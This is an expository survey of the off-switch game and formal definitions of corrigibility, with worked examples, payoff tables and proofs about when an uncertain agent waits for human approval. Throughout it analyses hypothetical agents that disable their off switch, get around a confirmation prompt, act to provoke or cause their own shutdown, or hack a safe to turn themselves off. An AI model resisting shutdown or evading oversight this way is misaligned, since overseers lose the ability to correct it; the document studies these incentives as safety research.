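# Single-agent corrigibility in the off-switch game: when an agent prefers waiting for human approval to acting or switching itself off

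## The shutdown problem and the rules of the off-switch game

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a single decision. An artificial agent, meaning a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, can take an action, and a human can switch the agent off. The agent may act without asking, propose the action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, devised the model to find out when an agent has a reason to let a human keep control of its off switch. They presented it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which they published in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

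The concern behind the model goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio address considered keeping intelligent machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Shutdown becomes a problem when an agent can take its off switch into account when it plans and can do something about it. Many systems don't pose this problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information about its off switch and no means of reaching it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

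### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The usual argument rests on a standard model of rational choice. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, which is higher the better the outcome is by the agent's standards. The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities. In this model, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. In this literature, saying that an agent "prefers" one option to another means only that the first has the higher expected utility.

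Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch a cup of coffee. Its utility is 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 5% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the switch working, its expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Disabling the switch first raises this to 1, so the robot disables the switch.

The robot gets no credit in that sum for staying on, but it has to stay on to fetch the coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, made the point in a line that people in the field now repeat constantly and that he put on a lecture slide (Russell, 2019): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine's interest in its own existence follows from having any purpose at all. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell stressed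 that this interest is neither inborn nor something its builders add.

Omohundro (2008) had made the general case some years before in *The basic AI drives*, using the word "drive" for a tendency that will be present in an advanced system unless its designers counteract it. These drives include protecting itself and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by its own standards.

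Omohundro argues that very capable systems will end up behaving like expected-utility maximisers because the alternatives are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and end up no better off. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and a perfectly consistent chooser acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This prediction leaves open how closely any existing system fits the description.

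Prominent researchers have objected to the coffee argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which Russell gave a simple version of the example. The robot is rewarded only for coffee, a human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell argued that the best plan includes pressing the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that attacking people would rarely be the best plan, because they retaliate and so endanger the robot. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that nobody competent would build a powerful machine with such a simple objective and no safeguards written into it. He also observed that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

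Zador's objection changes the numbers but not the reasoning. If disabling the switch lowers the coffee robot's utility by 0.03, the robot still does better by disabling it, at 0.97 against 0.95. If disabling it lowers utility by 0.10, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The robot therefore has an incentive to resist only when it loses less utility by disabling the switch than it would by risking shutdown, which is some reassurance about weak systems but less about strong ones. LeCun's objection is more fundamental because it depends on whether designers can write the right safeguards in advance. Russell thought the record suggested they could not, and pointed to social media platforms that had maximised clicks until their owners noticed that this was the wrong objective.

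A more careful criticism is that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help with one of its goals. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad applies this to shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). If respect for human preferences is among an agent's goals, staying on may serve one goal and damage another. We therefore can't infer what the agent will do until someone specifies its goals and their weights.

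This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the coffee example. An agent has an incentive to defeat its off switch if its goals give no weight to what the human wants, shutdown would interfere with those goals, and resisting is easy enough. A natural next step is to change the goals.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

The first formal attempt came from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Robert Miles had suggested the word the year before, from the ordinary adjective for something that can be corrected, and this paper introduced it to the research literature. In the paper's broad sense, a corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the default incentive to resist. This requires much more than tolerating an off switch. For instance, the system must also not deceive its programmers.

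Corrigibility is a broad idea, so Soares and colleagues focused on one part of it, the *shutdown problem*. In Thornley's later statement, which is the clearest, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition matters because an agent that never does anything is easy to switch off. Soares and colleagues wanted a case small enough to analyse, and did not expect anyone to use their formulas to build such a button into a real system.

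Soares and colleagues started with the idea of giving the agent two utility functions (rules that assign a utility to each outcome), one for ordinary work and one that rewards shutting down, with the button determining which of them counts. The difficulty is setting the reward for shutdown. If ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half, the agent expects 7. It would expect 10 if it could make sure that nobody pressed the button, so it would give up as much as 3 units of utility to block it. With a shutdown reward of 15, the agent expects 12.5 if it leaves the button alone and 15 if it makes sure the button is pressed, so it would give up as much as 2.5 units to get it pressed. They noted that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

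Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in this small example, because the agent becomes indifferent to the button. But it then also has no reason to give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey a shutdown command.

In the lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell traced the shutdown problem to the design stage. People build an off switch because they do not yet know whether they will want to use it. But a fixed reward function ranks "on" above "off" or the reverse, so they have to decide in advance. The resulting agent tends to be either dangerous or useless. They would like an agent for which shutdown becomes the better outcome exactly when the human chooses it.

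### The rules

The off-switch game gets this effect by making the human's utility the agent's goal and leaving the agent uncertain about what that utility is. Soares and colleagues had considered this kind of uncertainty and were doubtful about it, because an agent unsure of its goal may still be quite sure, and wrong, about how to find out what the goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless built the smallest model in which such uncertainty could make a difference.

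The game has two parties, an agent and a human, and one proposed action. The action has some utility U to the human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the agent has only a *belief* about it, meaning a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent moves first and has three options.

- **Act.** The agent carries out the action without asking. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this, but the option covers any means of going around the human.
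- **Wait.** The agent tells the human what it would like to do and leaves the decision open. The human then either approves, in which case the agent does what it proposed, or switches the agent off.
- **Off.** The agent switches itself off.

The game then ends, with these payoffs:

| The agent's choice | If the human would approve | If the human would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
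| Wait | U | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

The human's attitude makes a difference only in the middle row, because only an agent that waits gives the human a say.

Each cell has one number, instead of the two usual in a table for a two-player game, because both parties receive the same payoff, which is the human's utility. The agent gains nothing from finishing a task or remaining switched on, except to the extent that the human benefits. This strong assumption meets Thorstad's demand that somebody specify the agent's goals, and does so in the most favourable way possible, by making the human's good the agent's only goal.

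A software assistant could cancel a meeting to free its user's afternoon. Acting without asking is worth 5 if the user wanted the time and −8 if the meeting was important, but the assistant cannot see which is true. Waiting for approval is worth 5 if the user wanted the time and says yes, and 0 if the meeting was important and the user says no. Waiting can also turn out worse, because a distracted user might approve cancelling an important meeting (−8) or refuse a welcome cancellation (0). Switching itself off is always worth 0.

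Giving shutdown a utility of 0 is a convention, because only differences between utilities affect a choice. The modeller can fix one outcome at any value and measure the others relative to it. If the user's day is worth 100 with the assistant off and 105 with the meeting cancelled, U is 5. Shutdown can still be harmful when its utility is 0. Stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation could be terrible for the patient, in which case U for carrying on would be very large and positive.

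The human knows U but cannot simply tell the agent, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot write down their own utility function correctly, as is usual when anyone gives objectives to a complex system. The human can pass on some information beforehand, and the agent's belief represents the uncertainty that remains. This uncertainty can also be about facts. An agent that understood its user's wishes perfectly might still lack a fact that the user knows, and so choose an action that the user can see will be a disaster.

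The game is one of a family called *assistance games*, in which an agent maximises a human's utility without knowing what it is and treats the human's actions as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the general form in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

### A deliberately simple model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is useful beyond criminal cases because arms races and price wars share its structure. The off-switch game is likewise meant to represent more complex situations, with many people and machines, long histories, and communication, deception or physical force. At the extreme, they suggest, one player could represent all of humanity and the other all AI systems.

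*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) interprets the game even more broadly, as a model of any case in which an agent can hand a decision to a human. On this reading, the switch itself matters little, and the meeting example fits the game as well as a robot with a red button does.

The basic rules simplify the problem by assuming that the agent incurs no penalty for asking the human or disabling the switch, has only one action to consider, and decides only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested varying several of these assumptions in later work and expected the qualitative results to hold, but this has to be checked for each variation.

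### Who is playing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game as a cooperative game for two players, but they described the human by a fixed rule that does not respond to the agent's strategy. This rule, here called the *approval policy* and written π(U), is the probability that the human lets an action of utility U go ahead when asked. A human who never errs has π(U) = 1 for every good action and 0 for every bad one, while a distracted human's probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

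Wängberg and colleagues objected that this is not fully game theory, since a player who makes mistakes is not choosing rationally. They instead treated the human as a rational player whose goal is random, so that with some probability the human pursues the opposite of their own interests. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) treats the agent as the only decision-maker in the single-agent case, and the human as a probability model that the agent uses to calculate the value of waiting.

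This makes the analysis much easier. The decision now depends only on the agent's beliefs, not on the true value of U or the human's actual reliability, so two agents facing the same action and the same person can decide differently if their beliefs differ. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it believes waiting is worth at least as much as either acting or switching itself off.

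## The definition: waiting must be worth at least as much as acting or switching off

As a formula, the condition that Agrawal and colleagues set is a single inequality:

u(wait) ≥ max{u(act), u(off)}

Here u is the expected utility of an option under the agent's own beliefs, and max is the larger of the two values in braces. If waiting is worth more than both alternatives, the agent is *strictly corrigible*.

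The three values follow from the game's payoffs. Acting is worth E[U], the action's utility U averaged over the agent's belief. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. To calculate this, the agent multiplies each utility the action might have by π(U), the probability that the human would approve an action of that utility, and averages the results over its belief. Vetoes add nothing to this average because a veto leaves the agent off, which is worth 0.

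Agrawal and colleagues describe an agent that "weakly prefers to wait for human approval rather than act directly", where "weakly" allows a tie. Their formula also requires waiting to be worth at least as much as switching off, so an agent can fit this verbal description without satisfying the formula. The formula should be treated as the definition because all their calculations use it.

The quantity behind the inequality is older than the definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already subtracted the value of the better alternative from the value of waiting:

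Δ = u(wait) − max{u(act), u(off)}

They called Δ the agent's incentive to let itself be switched off, and studied how it changes with the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They used the word "corrigible" only in passing and did not define it by Δ. Wängberg and colleagues then stated the decision rule, under which the agent waits if Δ is at least 0. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off otherwise. The new step in 2026 was to define "corrigible" as having Δ of at least 0, which turned a measure of deference into a pass-or-fail test.

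### What vetoes and approvals are worth

Waiting and acting lead to different outcomes only if the human says no. Subtracting one value from the other gives

u(wait) − u(act) = E[π(U)U] − E[U] = −E[U(1 − π(U))]

The factor 1 − π(U) is the probability of a veto. A veto prevents harm when U is negative, which the minus sign makes a gain, and blocks a benefit when U is positive, which counts as a loss. The difference is therefore the harm that vetoes prevent minus the benefit they block, with each case weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

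Waiting and switching off lead to different outcomes only if the human says yes. Since off is worth 0,

u(wait) − u(off) = E[π(U)U]

This is the benefit approved less the harm approved.

A corrigible agent has to pass both comparisons, so Δ is the smaller of the two differences, a form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gave:

Δ = min{−E[U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]}

An agent therefore meets the definition if and only if it expects the human's vetoes to block at least as much harm as benefit, and the human's approvals to let through at least as much benefit as harm.

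The sign of E[U] determines which condition is harder to meet. If the agent expects the action to do good on average (E[U] > 0), its best alternative to waiting is to act, and Δ depends on the effect of the human's vetoes. If it expects the action to do harm on average (E[U] < 0), its best alternative is to switch off, and Δ depends on the effect of the human's approvals.

### A worked example

Suppose a software agent is considering deleting a folder of old files on a company's server. The agent believes with probability 0.9 that nobody needs the files, in which case deleting them is worth +10 because it frees space. With probability 0.1 somebody needs them, and deleting them is worth −50.

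Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and switching off is worth 0, so an agent that could not ask would delete the folder.

Suppose the agent can ask a human who knows whether anybody needs the files and always answers correctly. This human approves the deletion when it is worth +10 and vetoes it when it is worth −50. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so Δ = 9 − 4 = 5. The agent is strictly corrigible, even though it is already 90% sure the human will approve. The gain of 5 comes entirely from the 10% chance that a veto prevents a loss of 50.

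A different person might approve 90% of requests whatever they are about, perhaps because they click through most of them unread. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. That is less than the 4 from acting, so Δ = −0.4 and the agent deletes the folder without asking.

The table splits each case into benefits and harms, already multiplied by their probabilities.

| The human | Benefit approved | Harm approved | Benefit vetoed | Harm vetoed | Value of waiting | Δ |
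|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Approves 90% regardless | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The agent expects both people to approve 90% of the time, so it could not tell them apart by counting approvals and vetoes. The careless person gives the right answer in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But nine out of ten of the careless person's vetoes block deletions that would have been fine, whereas the careful person vetoes only harmful ones.

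The agent therefore needs to know more than the human's overall success rate. Wängberg and colleagues reduced the decision to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if it is good, its average harm if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. This is exact for the folder, where there is only one good outcome and one bad one. It can be inaccurate when the human's accuracy also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a good action is worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human approves the 19s but refuses the 1s. The average benefit is 10 and the human is right half the time, so multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of 5 per good action. The actual expected benefit is 9.5, because every action the human approves is worth 19.

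### The human as a random event

The result for the careless person holds generally. If the human approves with the same probability p whatever the action is worth, then π(U) = p and

u(wait) = p × E[U]

This value always lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting is never strictly best. It ties for best if the human approves everything and E[U] is at least 0, if the human vetoes everything and E[U] is at most 0, or if E[U] is exactly 0.

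Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this point by comparing the human with lightning. A lightning strike can switch a robot off, but it is not evidence that the robot was about to do something harmful. If the robot's action was worth taking and fitting a lightning rod had no downside, the robot would have every reason to fit one. For the same reason, it would disable an off switch if it thought the human pressed it at random.

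This also explains the behavior of the coffee robot, whose risk of shutdown did not depend on whether the coffee was worth fetching. U was certain to be 1 and π was 0.95, so Δ was 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. The robot disabled its switch because, given its goal, it could not treat the press as information.

How closely must approval follow U before waiting pays? For any approval policy, a standard identity splits the value of waiting into two parts:

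u(wait) = p̄ × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

Here p̄ is the average probability of approval, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together and is 0 if they are unrelated. The first term is what the agent would get from a human who approved just as often but at random. For the folder this is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 with either person, which is 0.4 worse than acting. The covariance is 0 for the careless person and 5.4 for the careful one, so Δ for the careful person is again 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. The agent is therefore corrigible only if the link between approval and U is strong enough to make up for the value that random answers would lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a version of this split for normally distributed beliefs, and they too interpreted the loss term as the effect of random shutdowns.

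### What the definition is a property of

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on its belief about U, its model of the human and the action it is considering, even though the definition is worded as a property of the agent. In the folder example, changing only the agent's model of the human lowered Δ from 5 to −0.4.

Changing only the action can have the same effect. Suppose the agent believes that the human decides correctly 95% of the time, whether a request is good or bad. For the folder, waiting is worth 8.3 and acting is worth 4, so the agent asks. Then it comes to some temporary files that it is 99.9% sure nobody needs, with the same stakes of +10 and −50. Acting is now worth 9.94 and waiting about 9.49, so the agent goes ahead without asking. The agent is corrigible about the folder but not about the temporary files, even though its opinion of the human hasn't changed. Someone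 would have to check every action the agent might consider before calling it corrigible without qualification.

The definition doesn't depend on the true U, so calling an agent corrigible doesn't guarantee good results. The person it waits for may approve a disastrous action, and an incorrigible agent may do some good by acting alone.

Other researchers define corrigibility by what an agent does. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) give each agent two ordinary actions and a further move that lets a human choose between them, and they call an agent corrigible when it makes that move. This usually agrees with the definition by preference if the agent reliably takes the option with the highest expected utility, but the two definitions can differ for other agents. For example, a file-deleting program with a hard-coded confirmation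 prompt asks every time, so its behaviour is corrigible. If it also evaluates its options and expects careless answers, its Δ is −0.4, so it fails the definition by preference and would do better by its own standards by getting around the prompt.

Soares and colleagues thought this kind of hidden incentive mattered a great deal, and argued that designers should build systems that never have a reason to resist, instead of building systems that have one and then blocking the ways they could act on it. They compared the second approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, to counteract the heating coil, which nobody would do. The definition by preference fits this aim better than a definition by behaviour does, but it is harder to check, because observers can see whether an agent asks but can't see its Δ without knowing its beliefs and its goal.

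### Ties

An agent with Δ = 0 counts as corrigible, but its expected utilities give it no reason to wait. Agrawal and colleagues included a rule in an earlier version of their paper that an indifferent agent waits. The published version omits this rule, so an agent could satisfy the definition and still act without waiting for approval every time.

Waiting can tie with acting even when the human isn't really in control. If the human approves every request, waiting to delete the folder is worth 4, the same as deleting it. The agent is then corrigible in the weak sense, even though the approval is a formality.

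Certainty also produces ties. Suppose the agent is sure that the human is always right. If it is also sure that nobody needs the files, it expects a yes, so waiting and acting are both worth 10. If it is sure that somebody does need them, it expects a no, so waiting and switching off are both worth 0. An agent that is certain of harm is therefore only weakly corrigible, which is an exception to Agrawal and colleagues' statement that, with a perfectly rational human, the agent is strictly corrigible whenever the action could be harmful. The original theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also requires some chance that the action is beneficial.

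A tie is a weak basis for oversight because anything that makes asking slightly worse will break it. If delay makes asking worth 0.01 less, an agent that was indifferent between waiting and acting now prefers to act. The indifferent agents that Soares and colleagues designed had the same weakness, since they would give up nothing to keep a shutdown button working. With Δ = 5, by contrast, the agent would still ask about the folder if asking were worth 4 less. Strict corrigibility with a good margin is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to rely on an agent's deference.

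### Why switching itself off counts against an agent

If the agent in the folder example is a little less confident, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the files being unwanted, acting is worth 8 − 10 = −2. With the careless human who approves 90% of requests, waiting is worth −1.8. Both are worse than switching off, which is worth 0, so the agent switches itself off.

This agent would meet Agrawal and colleagues' verbal definition because it prefers waiting to acting. It fails their formula, with Δ = −1.8, so it is classed as incorrigible. That label seems odd for an agent that has done no damage and has switched itself off without being told to.

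One reason for the classification is that the agent has still taken the decision away from the human. It estimated an 80% chance that the deletion was worth having, and now nobody will get to approve it. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which software agents control advertising campaigns, a marketing manager oversees them, and "off" means scrapping a campaign for good. An agent that scraps a campaign the manager would have launched has overruled the manager, just as it would have by launching one the manager would have stopped.

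Switching off also has no special status in the mathematics. Dable-Heath and colleagues recover the off-switch game from their own model by removing one agent and rescaling the payoffs so that one of the remaining agent's two ordinary actions is worth 0. "Off" is then just the name of that action. Agrawal and colleagues prove that reversing the sign of every utility in a belief leaves Δ unchanged, provided the human is as likely to approve an action worth some amount as to veto an action that does equal harm. For the folder, the reversed belief is −10 with probability 0.9 and +50 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth −4, waiting for a human who is always right is worth 5, and off is worth 0, so Δ is 5 as before. When Δ is negative and one agent acts, the agent with the reversed belief switches itself off. A definition that counted only acting as a failure would label these two agents differently,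 though they are equally reluctant to ask.

A solution to the shutdown problem must likewise rule out agents that cause their own shutdown, and Soares and colleagues found that designers can easily build one by accident. Suppose an agent that their formula has made indifferent to the button will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives the agent 10 whichever way the coin lands. The agent therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails, and people can no longer infer from a press of the button what a human wanted.

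Some researchers do not regard an agent's preference for being off as a fault. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such an agent by withholding shutdown until it completed its tasks, perhaps by locking the off button in a safe protected by codes. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, which would remove the danger.

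An agent of this kind can fail the inequality. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 for being off and 0 for staying on, and it proposes deleting the folder to the human who is always right. It expects a veto only 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.1 to it, while switching itself off is worth 1. This result is compatible with Goldstein and Robinson's proposal, which they present as a route to safety that does not depend on corrigibility. They grant that their agents might resist attempts to remove the shutdown goal. Wängberg and colleagues also list a preference for shutdown as a different approach to safety from the uncertainty about human wishes that the off-switch game studies.

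Thorstad's point applies even inside the game. Suppose the agent is certain that deleting the folder would be worth −50, and the only person available is the one who approves 90% of requests without reading them. Waiting is worth −45, so switching off is plainly better for the human, yet Δ is −45 and the agent counts as very incorrigible. Part of the problem is that the game has no option to drop a bad idea and carry on working, so "off" also has to represent this. Any competent assistant constantly discards bad ideas without asking, and few people would call that a failure to accept oversight.

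Including "off" in the inequality therefore makes sense for measuring how far an agent leaves decisions to a human, but a negative Δ is a poor warning sign without the sign of E[U]. When Δ is negative, the agent will act without permission if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if E[U] is negative. Whether switching off is a problem depends on what the human loses as a result.

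## Why an uncertain agent waits for a human who always chooses correctly

If an agent is sure that the human will answer correctly, approving an action when U is at least 0 and vetoing it otherwise, its Δ is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in the first theorem of their paper, and it is the main reason for thinking that uncertainty can lead an agent to accept an off switch. Δ is positive if the agent also thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

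### The proof

The proof starts from the earlier formula for Δ:

Δ = min{−E[U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]}

This human never vetoes a good action, so the left-hand term reduces to the harm that vetoes prevent:

H = Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

This is the probability that the action is harmful, multiplied by the average harm if it is. The human never approves a harmful action either, so the right-hand term reduces to the benefit that approvals let through:

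G = Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

So Δ is the smaller of H and G. Each is a probability multiplied by an average of positive amounts, so neither can be negative, and Δ ≥ 0. If the agent thinks harm and benefit are both possible, H and G are both positive, and so is Δ. For the folder, G is 9 and H is 5, so Δ is 5, as found earlier.

We can also prove that Δ ≥ 0 without averaging over the values of U. Waiting for this human always yields the larger of U and 0, so it does at least as well as acting or switching off in every case. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. Dominance is a stronger reason to wait than higher expected utility, because it holds whatever probabilities the agent gives to the cases.

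When the human always chooses correctly, an agent also gains nothing by disabling its switch, learning about U from another source and then deciding. Waiting already yields the larger of U and 0, which is the most anyone can get from this choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worried that an agent might do this if, unlike in their model, it had a source of information about U other than the human. That worry is serious only when the human can be wrong or asking reduces the payoff.

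### The value of free information

Uncertainty about goals usually makes no difference to a planning agent. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step planning, an agent that is unsure of its reward can replace each uncertain reward with its average without changing its behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that this only works if the agent can't learn anything more about the reward. Deleting the folder has an expected utility of 4, so acting is worth the same to the uncertain agent as to one that is certain of getting 4. But waiting is worth 9 to the uncertain agent and only 4 to the certain one, because only the uncertain agent can learn about the reward from the human's answer.

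This result has been compared to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent never lowers its expected utility by learning something at no cost before it chooses. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives the example of a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it has an expected value of −$0.50 and the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the likelier winner, and expects to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

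An agent that learns more before choosing can still pick the option that looks best now, so it will switch only if another option looks at least as good after learning. The original option's value, averaged over everything the agent might learn, equals its value now. Learning first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now, and it is worth more if some possible evidence would make the agent switch to something better.

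Because the human always chooses correctly, the agent can learn from the reply whether U is at least 0. If the agent could then choose for itself, it would act after a "yes" and switch itself off after a "no". Waiting therefore has the same result as learning the answer and then choosing, so Δ is the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning the answer before it decides.

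The agent gains from waiting only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, not just how good it is. Suppose it thinks that a deletion is worth either 10 or 100. It is very uncertain about U, but this human would approve the deletion in either case, so Δ is 0.

### How small the incentive can be

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stressed, their reasoning holds even for an agent that is highly confident its action is good, but such an agent may gain very little by waiting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average,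 so waiting is worth 18 and Δ is 8. Neth then shifts the range to between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5.

For a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is an exact formula. If μ is positive, Δ is the expected harm H, and a standard integral gives H = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If μ is negative, Δ is the expected benefit G, which has the same form with |μ| in place of μ. Both cases fit into one line:

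Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive a more general formula for an agent that is also unsure what the status quo is worth. It reduces to this one when the status quo is worth exactly 0. With σ = 1, the values are:

| μ | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
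| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.008 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.13% |

At μ = 3 the agent is strictly corrigible, but it expects only about one part in 8,000 more utility from waiting than from acting. If asking reduced its utility by 0.001, it would act instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for normal beliefs and found that it rises with σ and falls as μ moves away from 0. Both results follow from the formula, since the derivative of Δ with respect to σ is φ(μ/σ), which is always positive, and its derivative with respect to |μ| is −Φ(−|μ|/σ), which is always negative. For the agent with μ = 3, increasing σ from 1 to 3 raises Δ to 0.25, more than 600 times its previous value.

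### An agent that is certain

As σ shrinks to 0, so does Δ, and the agent becomes certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covered this case in a corollary, which states that waiting is optimal for an agent certain of U if and only if the human is rational. Their printed formula swaps its two cases, which would make Δ at least 0 for every human, however careless, and so contradict the corollary. The correct version follows directly from the definition.

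Suppose the agent is certain that U has some positive value u. Acting is worth u, and this beats switching off. Waiting is worth π(u)u, so

Δ = π(u)u − u = −u(1 − π(u))

This is 0 if the human is sure to approve and negative if there is any chance of a veto. Now suppose u is negative. Switching off is worth 0, and this beats acting, so

Δ = π(u)u

This is 0 if the human is sure to veto and negative if the human might approve. If u is 0, all three options tie.

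An agent with no uncertainty is therefore indifferent about waiting if the human is sure to be right about this action, and otherwise prefers not to wait. The coffee robot preferred not to wait because it was certain of its goal and might be switched off anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not find this surprising, since an agent that knows exactly what to do should prevent mistakes. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that an agent that had correctly removed all its uncertainty would not need an off switch. In his view, Soares and colleagues could get no further than making their agent indifferent to its shutdown button because they had assumed it had nothing left to learn about its utility.

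An agent can be certain and wrong, and Benavoli and colleagues showed how easily a designer can build such an agent by accident. They simulated an agent that learns what a human wants from 30 noisy comparisons between options and then chooses whether to act, wait or do nothing. They ran 1,000 simulations with randomly generated preferences and tried four ways of estimating them. The agent never waited when it computed only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, but it sometimes waited with each of the three methods that kept track of uncertainty. Thirty noisy comparisons do not justify certainty, but an agent with a single estimate cannot represent uncertainty, so it behaves as if it knew U.

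### Agents that do not value learning

Russell regards the theorem as an important step towards provably beneficial AI. Neth accepts the proof but argues that it rests on three assumptions that real agents may not meet. The agent must maximise expected utility, it must be certain that it will update its beliefs by *conditionalization*, and it must learn the human's actual preferences from the reply. Conditionalization means that after learning a fact, the agent's new probabilities equal its old probabilities given that fact. Neth argues that without the first two assumptions Good's theorem fails, so an agent may have no incentive to find out what the human wants.

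The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative to maximising expected utility that lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a reduced probability of getting it, such as the probability squared (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019, *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*).

They describe a lottery in which such an agent prefers to choose without learning more about its ticket. The agent holds one of 100 tickets and values each dollar equally. A safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The risky option has a 0.99 chance of paying at least $1,000 and a 0.10 chance of paying $1,000 more. The agent squares these probabilities, so it values the risky option at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1 and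 chooses the safe one. If it learned that its ticket was among the first 11, it would value the risky option at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and choose that instead. If it learned that its ticket was one of the others, both options would pay $1,000. Learning first therefore leads to the same payoffs as taking the risky option, which the agent values less than the safe one.

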